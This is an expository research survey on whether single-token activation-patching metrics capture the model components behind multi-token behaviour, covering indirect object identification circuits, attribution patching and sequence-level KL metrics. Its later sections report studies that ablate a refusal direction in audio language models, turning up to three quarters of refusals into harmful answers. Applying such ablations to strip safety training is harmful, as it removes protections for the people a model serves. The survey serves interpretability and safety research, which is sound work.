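# How well single-token patching metrics identify the components behind multi-token model behaviour

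## Activation patching and the next-token metric

Activation patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations. Researchers use it to find which parts of a language model cause a given behaviour. They run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy one internal value from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the part that produced the copied value is involved in how the model responds to the difference between the prompts. The output they measure is usually the model's prediction of a single next word.

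After the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, favours "Mary" over "John" as the next word. Replacing what attention head 9.9 contributes directly to that prediction sharply reduces the preference. A head found this way may also help a model keep track of who gave what to whom throughout a paragraph, but the experiment compared two names at only one point in one sentence. A paragraph has a hundred or more such points, and the prediction at each one depends on what the model has already written. A good deal of interpretability research depends on how well evidence about one word supports claims about longer text, because the behaviours that people most want to explain, such as a refusal or a worked solution, run to many words.

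### Where a patch goes in

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A program picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Generating a paragraph takes a couple of hundred of these steps, and a patching experiment with a next-token metric covers only one of them.

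Each token position has a vector called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and adds in information from those with high weight. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, and 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. The MLP layers, small feed-forward networks, work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token logits from the vector at the final position. Since that vector is a sum of contributions, a researcher can overwrite one contribution, leave the others alone and let the later layers recompute.

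### One patch, step by step

The choice between Mary and John is called indirect object identification, and it has become the standard test case for GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the task from sentence templates that introduce two names and then repeat one as the giver, so the right answer is the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since other words can follow too.

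Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through a patch on this task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes one word, so that Mary gives the bag, and the answer becomes "John". The experiment then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits for both names.
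3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the output of head 9.9, overwrite the activation with the saved clean one.
4. Compare the logits from steps 2 and 3.

The usual yardstick for the comparison is the logit difference, LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John). Softmax divides every token's score by the same total, and that total drops out of the subtraction, so LD also equals log P(Mary) − log P(John). Whatever makes the model expect a name of some kind drops out as well, because it raises both logits alike. To make results comparable, researchers put the effect on a scale from 0 to 1:

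$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if LD is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that raises it to −1.5 scores 0.25. A score of 0 means the patch left LD unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The researcher repeats the patch for every component of interest. When Nanda did this for the residual stream, the information about who was giving the bag was at the position of the repeated name in the early layers and moved to the last position around layers 7 and 8.

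Scores near 0.5 need careful interpretation. Nanda points out that with prompts as symmetrical as these, a patch that wiped out all the logits would score 0.5, because it would bring LD to zero. *Test, then Route* (2026) applies the same formula to patches at the last token of the prompt. To guard against such damage, its companion measure counts an answer as flipped only if the two candidate answers together still hold at least 0.30 of the probability.

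### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The experiment above copies clean values into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer. The reverse experiment copies corrupted values into a clean run to see which ones destroy it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the first denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

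Their example is a toy network in which components A and B feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, restoring only A in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, whereas breaking either A or B in a clean run ruins the output. If C needs only one input, restoring either is enough, and breaking only one changes nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss both A and B in one of the two cases. Denoising can also give a component a high score for passing on work that other components did, because a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of clean earlier layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which patches a 36-layer model from "short" to "long" answers and back, accordingly analyses the two flips separately and does not treat them as the necessity and sufficiency of one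 circuit.

GPT-2 small contains a network of the second type. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a variant that changes only a head's direct route to the logits and holds the other heads fixed, to identify three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. These heads give high weight to the right name and copy it to the output. To check that they had missed none, they knocked out all three together, and the logit difference fell by just 5% because other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, had taken over. Head 9.9 therefore fails the test of necessity even for the one word it is known for predicting.

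This kind of knockout is an ablation, which removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in the value from a matched prompt. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's average output, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. That average carries no information about who gives and who receives, but it preserves what all the sentences have in common, such as that a name belongs in this position.

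Such a study produces a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is responsible for a behaviour. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They traced it backwards from the output, starting with the heads that change the logit difference directly, then finding the heads that influence those, and so on. They therefore included all 26 heads because of an effect on two logits at the end of a sentence. They also used the logit difference to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness, and found that 87% of the difference remained when they knocked out everything outside the circuit.

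### Attribution patching

Patching each head at each position takes a separate run of the model every time, which becomes expensive in large models. Nanda proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, that estimates all the patches at once from gradients. If m is the metric (the logit difference, say) and a is an activation, then

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

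The first factor is how far the patch would move the activation, and the second is how steeply the metric changes as the activation starts to move. When a is a vector, the product is a dot product. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the gradients for every component in the model.

Nanda calculates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching on GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Since a backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes.

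Attribution patching approximates a nonlinear function with a linear one. In Nanda's tests on the Mary and John task, the estimate was close to the result of real patching for small changes, such as the output of one head, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. It can also miss a component entirely, because an attention weight very close to zero has almost no gradient, even if a full swap would change the weight a lot. Nanda recommends using the method to shortlist components and then checking them with real patches.

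### Why one token became the standard

Attribution patching needs a metric with a gradient. The logit difference has one, but generated text has no direct gradient because the model selects a single token at each step, so a small change to an activation either leaves that selection unchanged or switches it to another token. A next-token score also takes less compute. It needs one forward pass per patch, while a 200-token answer needs 200 successive steps for every component tested, and more if the researcher wants several random samples. A person or another model must then judge whether the answer counts as a refusal or a correct solution, whereas the logit difference can be calculated directly. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a search for the internal signals behind GPT-2 small's mistakes, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) say they chose the Mary and John task partly because the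 right answer is one token, "so success is easy to score".

The convenience of the next-token metric has shaped the tasks researchers choose. The names in Wang and colleagues' sentences are all single tokens. For the arithmetic task in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) capped the operands at 250 for addition and subtraction and at 23 for multiplication, because the tokeniser splits large integers into pieces. For another task, in which the model must give a year later than a given one, they kept only years that split into two two-digit tokens. These choices are sensible for studying a method, but they also mean that the behaviours with the best-understood circuits are ones that already fitted into a single token.

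Newer work still mostly uses next-token metrics. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, aim to find circuits without the corrupted prompt used in the usual method, but they still define a task as a set of inputs plus a metric on the next-token logits. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the model's original confidence rating with the mean logit of nine alternatives, and also counts how often the first token changes. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values off bar charts, is an exception. It scores the complete answer by teacher forcing to avoid reducing a long number to its first token.

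### Disagreement at a single token

Even when a task is reduced to one token, the metric used to score that token changes which parts of the model look important. Zhang and Nanda showed this in GPT-2 XL with factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier work had located the recall of the fact in the MLP layers at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every position, five adjacent layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens, once with probability as the metric and once with the logit difference. They corrupted the prompts in two ways, by replacing the subject with another ("The Colosseum") or by adding random noise to the vectors that encode the subject.

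| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With the same model and the same patched components, the last subject token appears to dominate at 4.33, is barely ahead of the middle tokens at 1.22, and falls behind them at 0.77.

Probability cannot go below zero, which limits how well it can reveal heads that make the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03, barely past their cut-off for calling a head important. Head 11.10 stood out when they measured logit difference but went undetected when they measured probability. The choice of which word to corrupt mattered at least as much. Using logit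 difference, they found only one of the three name movers, 9.9, when they replaced the repeated name with the other name, but found all three when they replaced the two earlier names. Zhang and colleagues cite later studies in which different corrupted prompts for the same task led to systematically different circuits.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. They reason that components add to the residual stream, so a head tends to shift the logit difference by a similar amount regardless of the other components. Its effect on probability depends heavily on the starting point. The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Log-probability is less sensitive to the starting point, but it flattens out once the right answer is the most likely one. Accuracy changes only when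 the top answer changes, so the component that happens to change it may get all the credit. They would use accuracy only to confirm a finished circuit.

Their preferred metric, the logit difference, also has a weakness, because it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls even if the right answer's logit does not rise. A corrupted run typically gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will look like a partial recovery. They suggest checking the two answers separately. The remaining candidate, the KL divergence, measures how much the patched and clean probability distributions differ over the entire vocabulary. It doesn't require choosing a pair of answers, but it also picks up changes that are irrelevant to the task. In these experiments, it too is measured at only one position in the text.

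## What one prediction leaves out of a longer output

When an answer has several tokens, researchers can measure a patch's effect on one prediction, on the probability of a response chosen in advance, or on the text the patched model generates on its own. The same component can look decisive by one measure and irrelevant by another.

### Three effects of one patch

A single-token metric can be a proxy for a longer behaviour if some token marks where the behaviour begins. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies how models cite sources in answers based on retrieved documents. Its metric is the logit of an opening square bracket minus the logit of a full stop. A patch that raises this difference makes the model more likely to begin a citation. The tokens that identify the source come after the bracket, so the metric does not measure whether the model cites the right document. Zhang and colleagues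 follow a similar convention for country names, scoring only the first token of names that take several, such as "Turkmenistan".

To score a whole answer, researchers use teacher forcing. They append a fixed response to the prompt, run the model over the combined text, and read off the probability it gives to each token of the response. The model always conditions on the response's own earlier tokens, even at points where it would have written something else. The logs of these probabilities add up to the sequence log-probability of the response y₁, …, yₙ to the prompt x:

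$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

By the chain rule of probability, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens, is the log of the probability that the model would begin its answer with exactly those tokens if it sampled each one from its own distribution.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* builds a patching score on this quantity. It takes the sequence log-probability of the answer that fits the original chart and subtracts that of the answer that fits the altered chart. This margin replaces LD in the usual 0-to-1 formula. It equals the logit difference when the answers are one token long, but the two can differ for longer answers. If the answers are 42 and 47 and each digit is a token, both answers begin with "4", so the logit difference at the first token is zero whatever the patch does. In the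 margin, the log-probability of "4" cancels, which leaves log P(2 after 4) − log P(7 after 4), the difference at the token where the answers diverge.

In free generation, the patched model writes its own text instead of being given a fixed response. It conditions each token on those it has already written, and the researcher counts how often the text shows the behaviour. The result depends on the decoding rule as well as the model, because the same model can produce one answer when it always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) and another when it samples at random.

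Some experiments record more than one of these effects. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) intervenes on neurons in four small models, always at the last token of the prompt. In one of its studies, the model must get from an intermediate "bridge" entity, such as Simba, to a final answer, such as Scar. The metric is the logit of the answer's first token minus that of the bridge's first token. The study also checks whether the bridge becomes the most likely next token, and generates text greedily with the intervention in place. This design allows a direct comparison between the effect on one prediction and the effect on generated text.

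### The answer "forty two"

A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge over just two tokens. The right answer is "forty two". The unpatched model gives "forty" a probability of 0.9 and, after "forty", gives "two" a probability of 0.9. Ablating component T halves the probability of "forty", while ablating component U lowers the probability of "two" after "forty" to 0.5. Neither ablation changes anything else.

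| Ablated component | P("forty") | P("two" after "forty") | Fall in first-token log-probability | Fall in sequence log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – |
| T | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| U | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 |

The fall for T is ln(0.9/0.45) = 0.69, and the fall for U is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. U matters almost as much as T to the whole answer, but appears to have no role when judged by the first token alone. A researcher who shortlisted components by their first-token scores would discard U before testing anything on the full answer.

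If the model samples its tokens, free generation agrees with the sequence log-probability. The model writes exactly "forty two" 81% of the time when intact, 40.5% of the time without T and 45% of the time without U. With greedy decoding, the ablations may have no visible effect. Without T, "forty" has a probability of 0.45 and is still chosen unless another token has a higher probability. Without U, "two" has a probability of 0.5, so another token can at most tie with it.

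Teacher forcing can also exaggerate an effect, because it scores only one wording. Suppose all the probability that "forty" loses when T is removed moves to "The", and the model then writes "The answer is forty two". The log-probability of the fixed response still falls by 0.69, but the model's answers are as accurate as before.

### Sun's two metrics

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes two patching metrics for multi-token answers. *Query Circuits* (2025) attributes the lack of circuit discovery methods for such answers to the difficulty of measuring each component's contribution across several forward passes.

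Sun's metrics use the KL divergence. For two distributions over the next token, P from the unpatched model and P′ from the patched one, it is

$$KL(P \parallel P') = \sum_{t} P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

The simpler of the two metrics takes a prompt p and its expected output t₁\*, …, tₙ\*, and adds up the divergence at each position under teacher forcing:

$$\text{NextToken}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} KL\big(P(t_i \mid p, t^*_1, \ldots, t^*_{i-1}) \parallel P'(t_i \mid p, t^*_1, \ldots, t^*_{i-1})\big)$$

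Sun calls this "next-token patching". Each term compares predictions of one next token, but the sum covers every position in the answer, so it is a single-token metric in the sense of the previous section only if n = 1. Sun used it to score the connections inside Gemma-2-2B on addition problems with operands of up to eight digits. Those scores are evidence about predictions throughout the answer, so they do not show that first-token patching works.

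"Joint-token patching" compares the probabilities that the two models give to entire outputs:

$$\text{JointToken}(p) = KL\big(P(t_1 \ldots t_n \mid p) \parallel P'(t_1 \ldots t_n \mid p)\big)$$

The difference between the metrics becomes clear when n = 2. By the chain rule, the log-ratio for a pair of tokens is the log-ratio for the first token plus the log-ratio for the second token given the first. Averaging over the pairs that the unpatched model would write gives

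$$\text{JointToken}(p) = KL\big(P(t_1 \mid p) \parallel P'(t_1 \mid p)\big) + \sum_{t_1} P(t_1 \mid p)\, KL\big(P(t_2 \mid p, t_1) \parallel P'(t_2 \mid p, t_1)\big)$$

At the second position, NextToken measures only the effect on what follows the expected first token. JointToken measures the effect after every possible first token, weighted by how often the unpatched model would choose that token. In the "forty two" example, if the probability lost by the correct token spreads over the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, T scores 0.45 on both metrics, while U scores 0.37 on NextToken and 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.33 on JointToken. U scores lower on JointToken because the unpatched model chooses "forty" first only 90% of the time, and U has no effect after other first tokens.

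Sun sums up the two like this:

| | Next-token patching | Joint-token patching |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Token | Sequence |
| Focus | Local effects, step by step | Coherence across several tokens |
| Computational cost | Exact computation is possible | High, so it needs approximations |
| Insight | Fine-grained, task-specific behaviour | Broader dependencies between tokens |

The joint divergence measures how different two distributions over texts are, so calling it a measure of "coherence" is a slight overstatement. A patch that makes the model open with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" could score high without making any answer less coherent.

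The number of possible openings grows rapidly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second position requires 50,000 separate comparisons, and the third would require 2.5 billion. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) describe the usual alternative, which is to sample responses from P and average log P(y) − log P′(y) over them. That estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot from sample to sample and can even be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Their improved estimator also samples responses from P, but it computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position along a response and adds the results. They prove that its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate.

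This procedure links Sun's two metrics. If the fixed response in NextToken was sampled from the unpatched model, the sum is a one-sample version of the estimator of Amini and colleagues, and its average over many such responses is the joint divergence for outputs of that length. If the response is a reference answer from a dataset, the sum no longer estimates the joint divergence. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models that handle images and text, similarly notes that the per-token sum in its own objective no longer exactly equals the divergence between full sequences when the prefixes are teacher-forced. Sun worked with both kinds of response, using correct answers for the addition problems and proposing a response sampled from the model for open-ended output.

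JointToken is also biased, because the weights in its expansion come from the unpatched model. Research on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", has examined the consequences. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) show that the divergence from teacher to student is a sum of per-token divergences along text the teacher generates. Swapping the two models makes the sum run along the student's text instead. In a patching experiment, the unpatched model corresponds to the teacher and the patched model to the student.

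JointToken therefore gives little weight to text that only the patched model writes. Suppose a patch raises the probability of some opening token from 0.01 to 0.5 and also makes the model ramble after writing it. The metric counts the shift at the first token in full but multiplies the change in the later text by 0.01, even though half of the patched model's answers now start with that token. Swapping P and P′ would raise the weight to 0.5, but the researcher would then have to generate new text for every component instead of reusing the unpatched model's responses.

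### From the first token to the behaviour

None of these scores says whether an answer is still a refusal or still correct. To connect them to a behaviour, let b(t) be the chance that a response shows the behaviour given that its first token is t, and let b′(t) be the same chance in the patched model. The overall rate of the behaviour is then the sum of P(t)b(t) over all first tokens in the unpatched model, and the sum of P′(t)b′(t) in the patched one. Subtracting one from the other, after adding and removing the sum of P′(t)b(t), gives

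$$\text{change in rate} = \sum_t \big(P'(t) - P(t)\big)\, b(t) + \sum_t P'(t)\, \big(b'(t) - b(t)\big)$$

This elementary arithmetic and the numbers that follow were worked out here, not taken from a study. The sum on the left, which could be called the opening effect, covers the change in how often the model opens with each token. The sum on the right, the continuation effect, covers the change in what happens after each opening.

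A metric computed at the first token depends only on P and P′ at that position, so it can carry information only about the opening effect. That information is useful only if b differs between tokens. If every opening leads to the behaviour equally often, the opening effect is zero however much the probabilities change, because the changes P′(t) − P(t) add up to zero.

A hypothetical model opens its output with either token A or token B. It shows the behaviour with probability 0.95 after A and 0.2 after B. A patch lowers P(A) from 0.99 to 0.5 without changing how the model continues after either token.

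- Before the patch, the rate is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.9425.
- After the patch, it is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575.

If b is 0.95 for both tokens, the same patch leaves the rate at 0.95. The logit difference between A and B drops from 4.6 to 0 in both cases, so the metric doesn't show whether patching a component removes over a third of the model's successes or only changes its opening word.

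A different patch might leave P(A) at 0.99 but lower the chance of the behaviour after A from 0.95 to 0.58. The behaviour's overall rate would then fall to 0.576, almost exactly as far as with the harmful patch above, while every first-token metric would be zero. The possible size of the continuation effect depends partly on whether the patch stays active after the first token.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured something very close to how much b varies in practice. They took GPT-3.5's responses to questions from seven tasks. At each position in a response, they replaced the token with each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them. After each replacement, they sampled 30 continuations and used another model to extract the final answers. The distribution of answers after each token is b(t), with one value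 for every possible answer. They used no patches, so their results concern only an intact model.

One question asked the model to identify an American actress born on a certain date. For about the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model had to write a name, and it wrote "Mia", after which nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Writing "Robin" there instead led to a completely different distribution of answers. The identity above holds at any position if the earlier text stays fixed, so a metric applied at token 34 could have measured a large opening effect, which a metric applied at the first token of the response would have missed.

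Bigelow and colleagues then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the likely answer during each response. They found such changes in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, 43% of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 27% of school maths problems from GSM8k, but in none of the responses to a simple coin-flip task. In the maths problems and the task that includes the actress question, most of the changes came around the middle of the response. These percentages are rough, with only 30 questions per task, but they cast doubt on the assumption that the first token usually decides the answer. The decisive tokens were sometimes trivial. In one maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

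An intervention on activations can change a longer output by changing a single token. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakens a direction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favours frequent tokens. In three GSM8K problems, the normal and altered solutions are identical until they diverge at one token. After "There are 4 friends", for instance, the unaltered model writes a comma and later leaves the birthday host out of the count, while the altered model writes "invited" and counts everyone. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and does not analyse the causal effect of the diverging token, so the intervention may also have helped at later tokens.

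At other positions the model is undecided and the choice makes no difference. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) criticises methods that find forks by looking for high uncertainty about the next token, because they often flag places where the candidates mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". The paper instead finds forks by swapping the token and sampling continuations. A patch that shifts probability between two such candidates gets a large score but has no effect on the behaviour, as in the harmless case from the example. Refusals are supposed to be the opposite, since an opener such as "I cannot" seems to determine most of what follows.

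### What each measurement costs

Teacher forcing takes much less compute than scoring a whole response might suggest, because the response is already written and the model can process all its tokens in parallel in one forward pass. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 100 prompts takes 14,400 patched passes with either a first-token metric or a sequence log-probability. The passes for the sequence metric are longer, since a 100-token prompt with a 200-token response makes 300 tokens to process. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that calculating a metric takes little compute compared with the forward pass it relies on. Anyone who has run the model over a full response can therefore record the first-token score as well, with almost no extra compute, and see where the two metrics disagree.

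Scores for a fixed response also have gradients, so attribution patching works on them. Sun uses a more accurate variant that takes gradients at five points between the old and new activations instead of one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the plain version has an average error, relative to exact patching, of 4.4% for attention heads and 35.2% for individual neurons. Its metric is the log-probability of one correct next token, so the figures do not measure how errors accumulate over a long response.

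Free generation takes much more compute and gives noisier results. For the same 144 heads and 100 prompts, sampling 30 answers of 200 tokens each means generating 86.4 million tokens. If a behaviour's true rate is 0.5, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of 0.09, which would hide a change of a few percentage points on any single prompt. Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but it also mixes prompts where the component matters with prompts where it does not.

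Measuring b directly is even more expensive. The analysis by Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per response, which cost roughly two dollars with GPT-3.5, so they used only 30 questions per task. This sampling measured b at every position in an unpatched model. Measuring b′ would require repeating the sampling for each component.

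## Whether the first token stands for the whole answer

Refusal seems well suited to a first-token metric, because models phrase most refusals in a few stock ways. According to *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and analysing conversational agents, Llama-3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to a harmful request. For harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", at only 0.26. If "I" usually leads to a refusal, a component that raises its probability should help the model refuse.

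That inference depends on what the model writes after the first token. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) provides some of the evidence needed to check it. Audio language models attach a speech front end to a text model that already has safety training, and Foo and Lee investigated which part a refusal depends on. They measured the effects of their interventions at the first token, then let the models write full answers under some of those interventions.

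### A margin between two groups of openers

Foo and Lee drew up a list of words that tend to open a refusal, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and another of words that tend to open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". They fixed both lists before running any intervention. If R and C are the sets of tokens on the lists, and z_t(x) is the logit of token t at the start of the reply to prompt x, their margin is

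$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

This extends the logit difference from two tokens to two groups of tokens, so G is the log odds that the reply opens with a word from the refusal list rather than the compliance list. A margin of 0 means even odds. Qwen2.5-Omni averages 6.85 on harmful requests, which means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a refusal opener.

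The dataset has 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, all read by a synthetic voice. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same subject. Foo and Lee looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of request, removed it at one layer at a time and recorded the change in G. To test whether the effect extends to new kinds of request, they held out four categories (238 pairs), found the direction using the other ten and measured the change only on the held-out pairs. As a control, they removed random directions in the same way.

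In Qwen2.5-Omni, the ablation lowered the margin by 7.10 at layer 16 but by only 0.10 at layer 8. It lowered the margin by 0.013 where the front end connects to the language model, and random directions never moved it by more than 0.02. By this metric, refusal depends on the middle and later layers of the text model, and the other models showed a similar pattern. The size of the effect is less certain than its location. Foo and Lee had generated the harmless requests from templates. When they used more natural ones to find the direction, the drop at layer 16 shrank to 1.79.

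### Similar changes, different answers

With the ablation in place, the models wrote answers of up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The last column below gives the share of the model's original refusals that turned into harmful answers. The column before it is the baseline plus the change.

| Model | Baseline margin | Change | Margin left | Refusals turned harmful |
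|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 0.49 |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 0.10 |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0.00 |

Ultravox had the largest change in margin, yet only a tenth of its refusals became harmful answers. Voxtral had the smallest change and lost about half of its refusals. Ranking the four ablations by their effect on the first token gives a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the full answers. The comparison covers one layer in each of four models, not several components in one model, so it isn't a direct test of how well the metric ranks components. But it shows that a drop of six or seven in the margin can accompany very different effects on the text.

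An obvious explanation is that whether an answer changes depends on whether the margin falls below zero, however far it has moved. In Ultravox, the odds of a refusal opener start at about 500,000 to 1 and end at about 230 to 1, so greedy decoding would still choose the refusal opener. Foo and Lee suggest that the high baselines of Ultravox and DeSTA may partly explain why so few of their answers changed. The table supports this to some extent, since the two models whose margins end below zero lost far more refusals than the two whose margins stay above it.

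Within each pair, though, the final values put the models in the wrong order. Voxtral ends further below zero than Qwen2.5-Omni but lost fewer refusals, and DeSTA ends closer to zero than Ultravox but lost no refusals. A fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, starts at 2.97 and drops by 4.22, so it also ends below zero, but only 24% of its refusals became harmful answers. This result is weaker evidence than the others because Foo and Lee had to use the same 41 refused prompts to find the model's direction and to measure the effect.

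Averaging may explain some of the mismatch, because an average margin of 5.43 can include prompts well below zero, where a few Ultravox answers could change. The subtraction is also only approximate, because the baselines and the changes in margin come from separate runs, although Foo and Lee report the fall from 6.85 to −0.25 directly for Qwen2.5-Omni. Testing the explanation properly would require each prompt's margin after ablation and the answer the model wrote to that prompt. A count of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful would also help, since a model can begin with "Sure" and then write something useless.

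Foo and Lee compared the margin with individual answers in Qwen2.5-Omni. For 180 outputs, 120 from the intact model and 60 from the ablated one, they checked whether the sign of G matched a label based on the full text. It matched for 81% of all outputs and 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3, but for only 70% of the ablated outputs, whose margins were mostly near zero. The overall and ablated figures imply a match rate of about 86% for the intact model. The metric was therefore least reliable on the outputs for which a component study most needs it, because an ablation that works brings the margin close to zero.

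The first word the model wrote was a much better guide to whether it refused than the margin was. In the saved outputs of Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals open with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers opens with "I". The margin may have done worse because some answers opened with a word on neither list, so G compared two groups of tokens that the model was not about to use. The labels could also be responsible. For the ablated outputs, they came from a classifier that detects harmful content, so a harmless reply that opens with "Sure" might have counted as a disagreement. Foo and Lee do not give a breakdown that would settle this.

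### Where a refusal becomes a refusal

In a typical refusal, the words that carry the meaning come several tokens after the start. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) developed a way to preserve a model's refusals at high temperature, where sampling is more random. In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". The tokeniser splits "I'm" in two, so "sorry" is the third token, and "cannot", or the first part of "can't" or "don't", is the seventh. A first-token metric is therefore a score for the word "I", and it works only if the model rarely begins other replies with "I".

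Whether the first token stands for the whole answer depends on the model. Some Gemma-4 refusals begin with "I can help you with X", and the refusal comes only in a later sentence. Howard and colleagues could not add "I can help" to their list of refusal openings because it also begins answers that do help. Some other words on Foo and Lee's refusal list have the same problem. In the examples that Howard and colleagues gave their annotators, "As a large language model, I do not have" starts a refusal, while "As a university representative," starts an answer in which the model plays its assigned role. Some refusals have no stock opener and begin with a statement such as "Using stolen card data is illegal and unethical."

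Refusals that start as compliance were rare in these tests. Across seven models, Howard and colleagues found 31 among 8,512 refusals produced with greedy decoding, and all but one came from two small Gemma-4 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In these replies the model declined a median of 22 tokens in, usually before it provided anything the user asked for.

Changes in wording were far more common than changes in whether the model refused. At each temperature, Howard and colleagues sampled over 10,000 replies to harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding. As they raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the share of replies with a familiar refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, while the share of coherent replies that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Other kinds of refusal replaced most of the lost openings. Some of these still begin with "I", such as "I would advise against",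 so a metric based on that token alone would have captured less of the shift than a metric based on whole phrases.

There is good evidence that the model's state just before the first token contains a lot of information about the coming answer. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models (guessing gives 0.5), so it almost always scored a prompt the model would refuse above one it would answer. But information can be present at a layer without the output depending on it there. Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, where removing the direction barely changed the margin. Howard and colleagues also traced the layers at which "sorry" and "cannot" become the model's top prediction, mostly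 around layer 22 of 28, but they caution that this does not identify where the refusal is determined.

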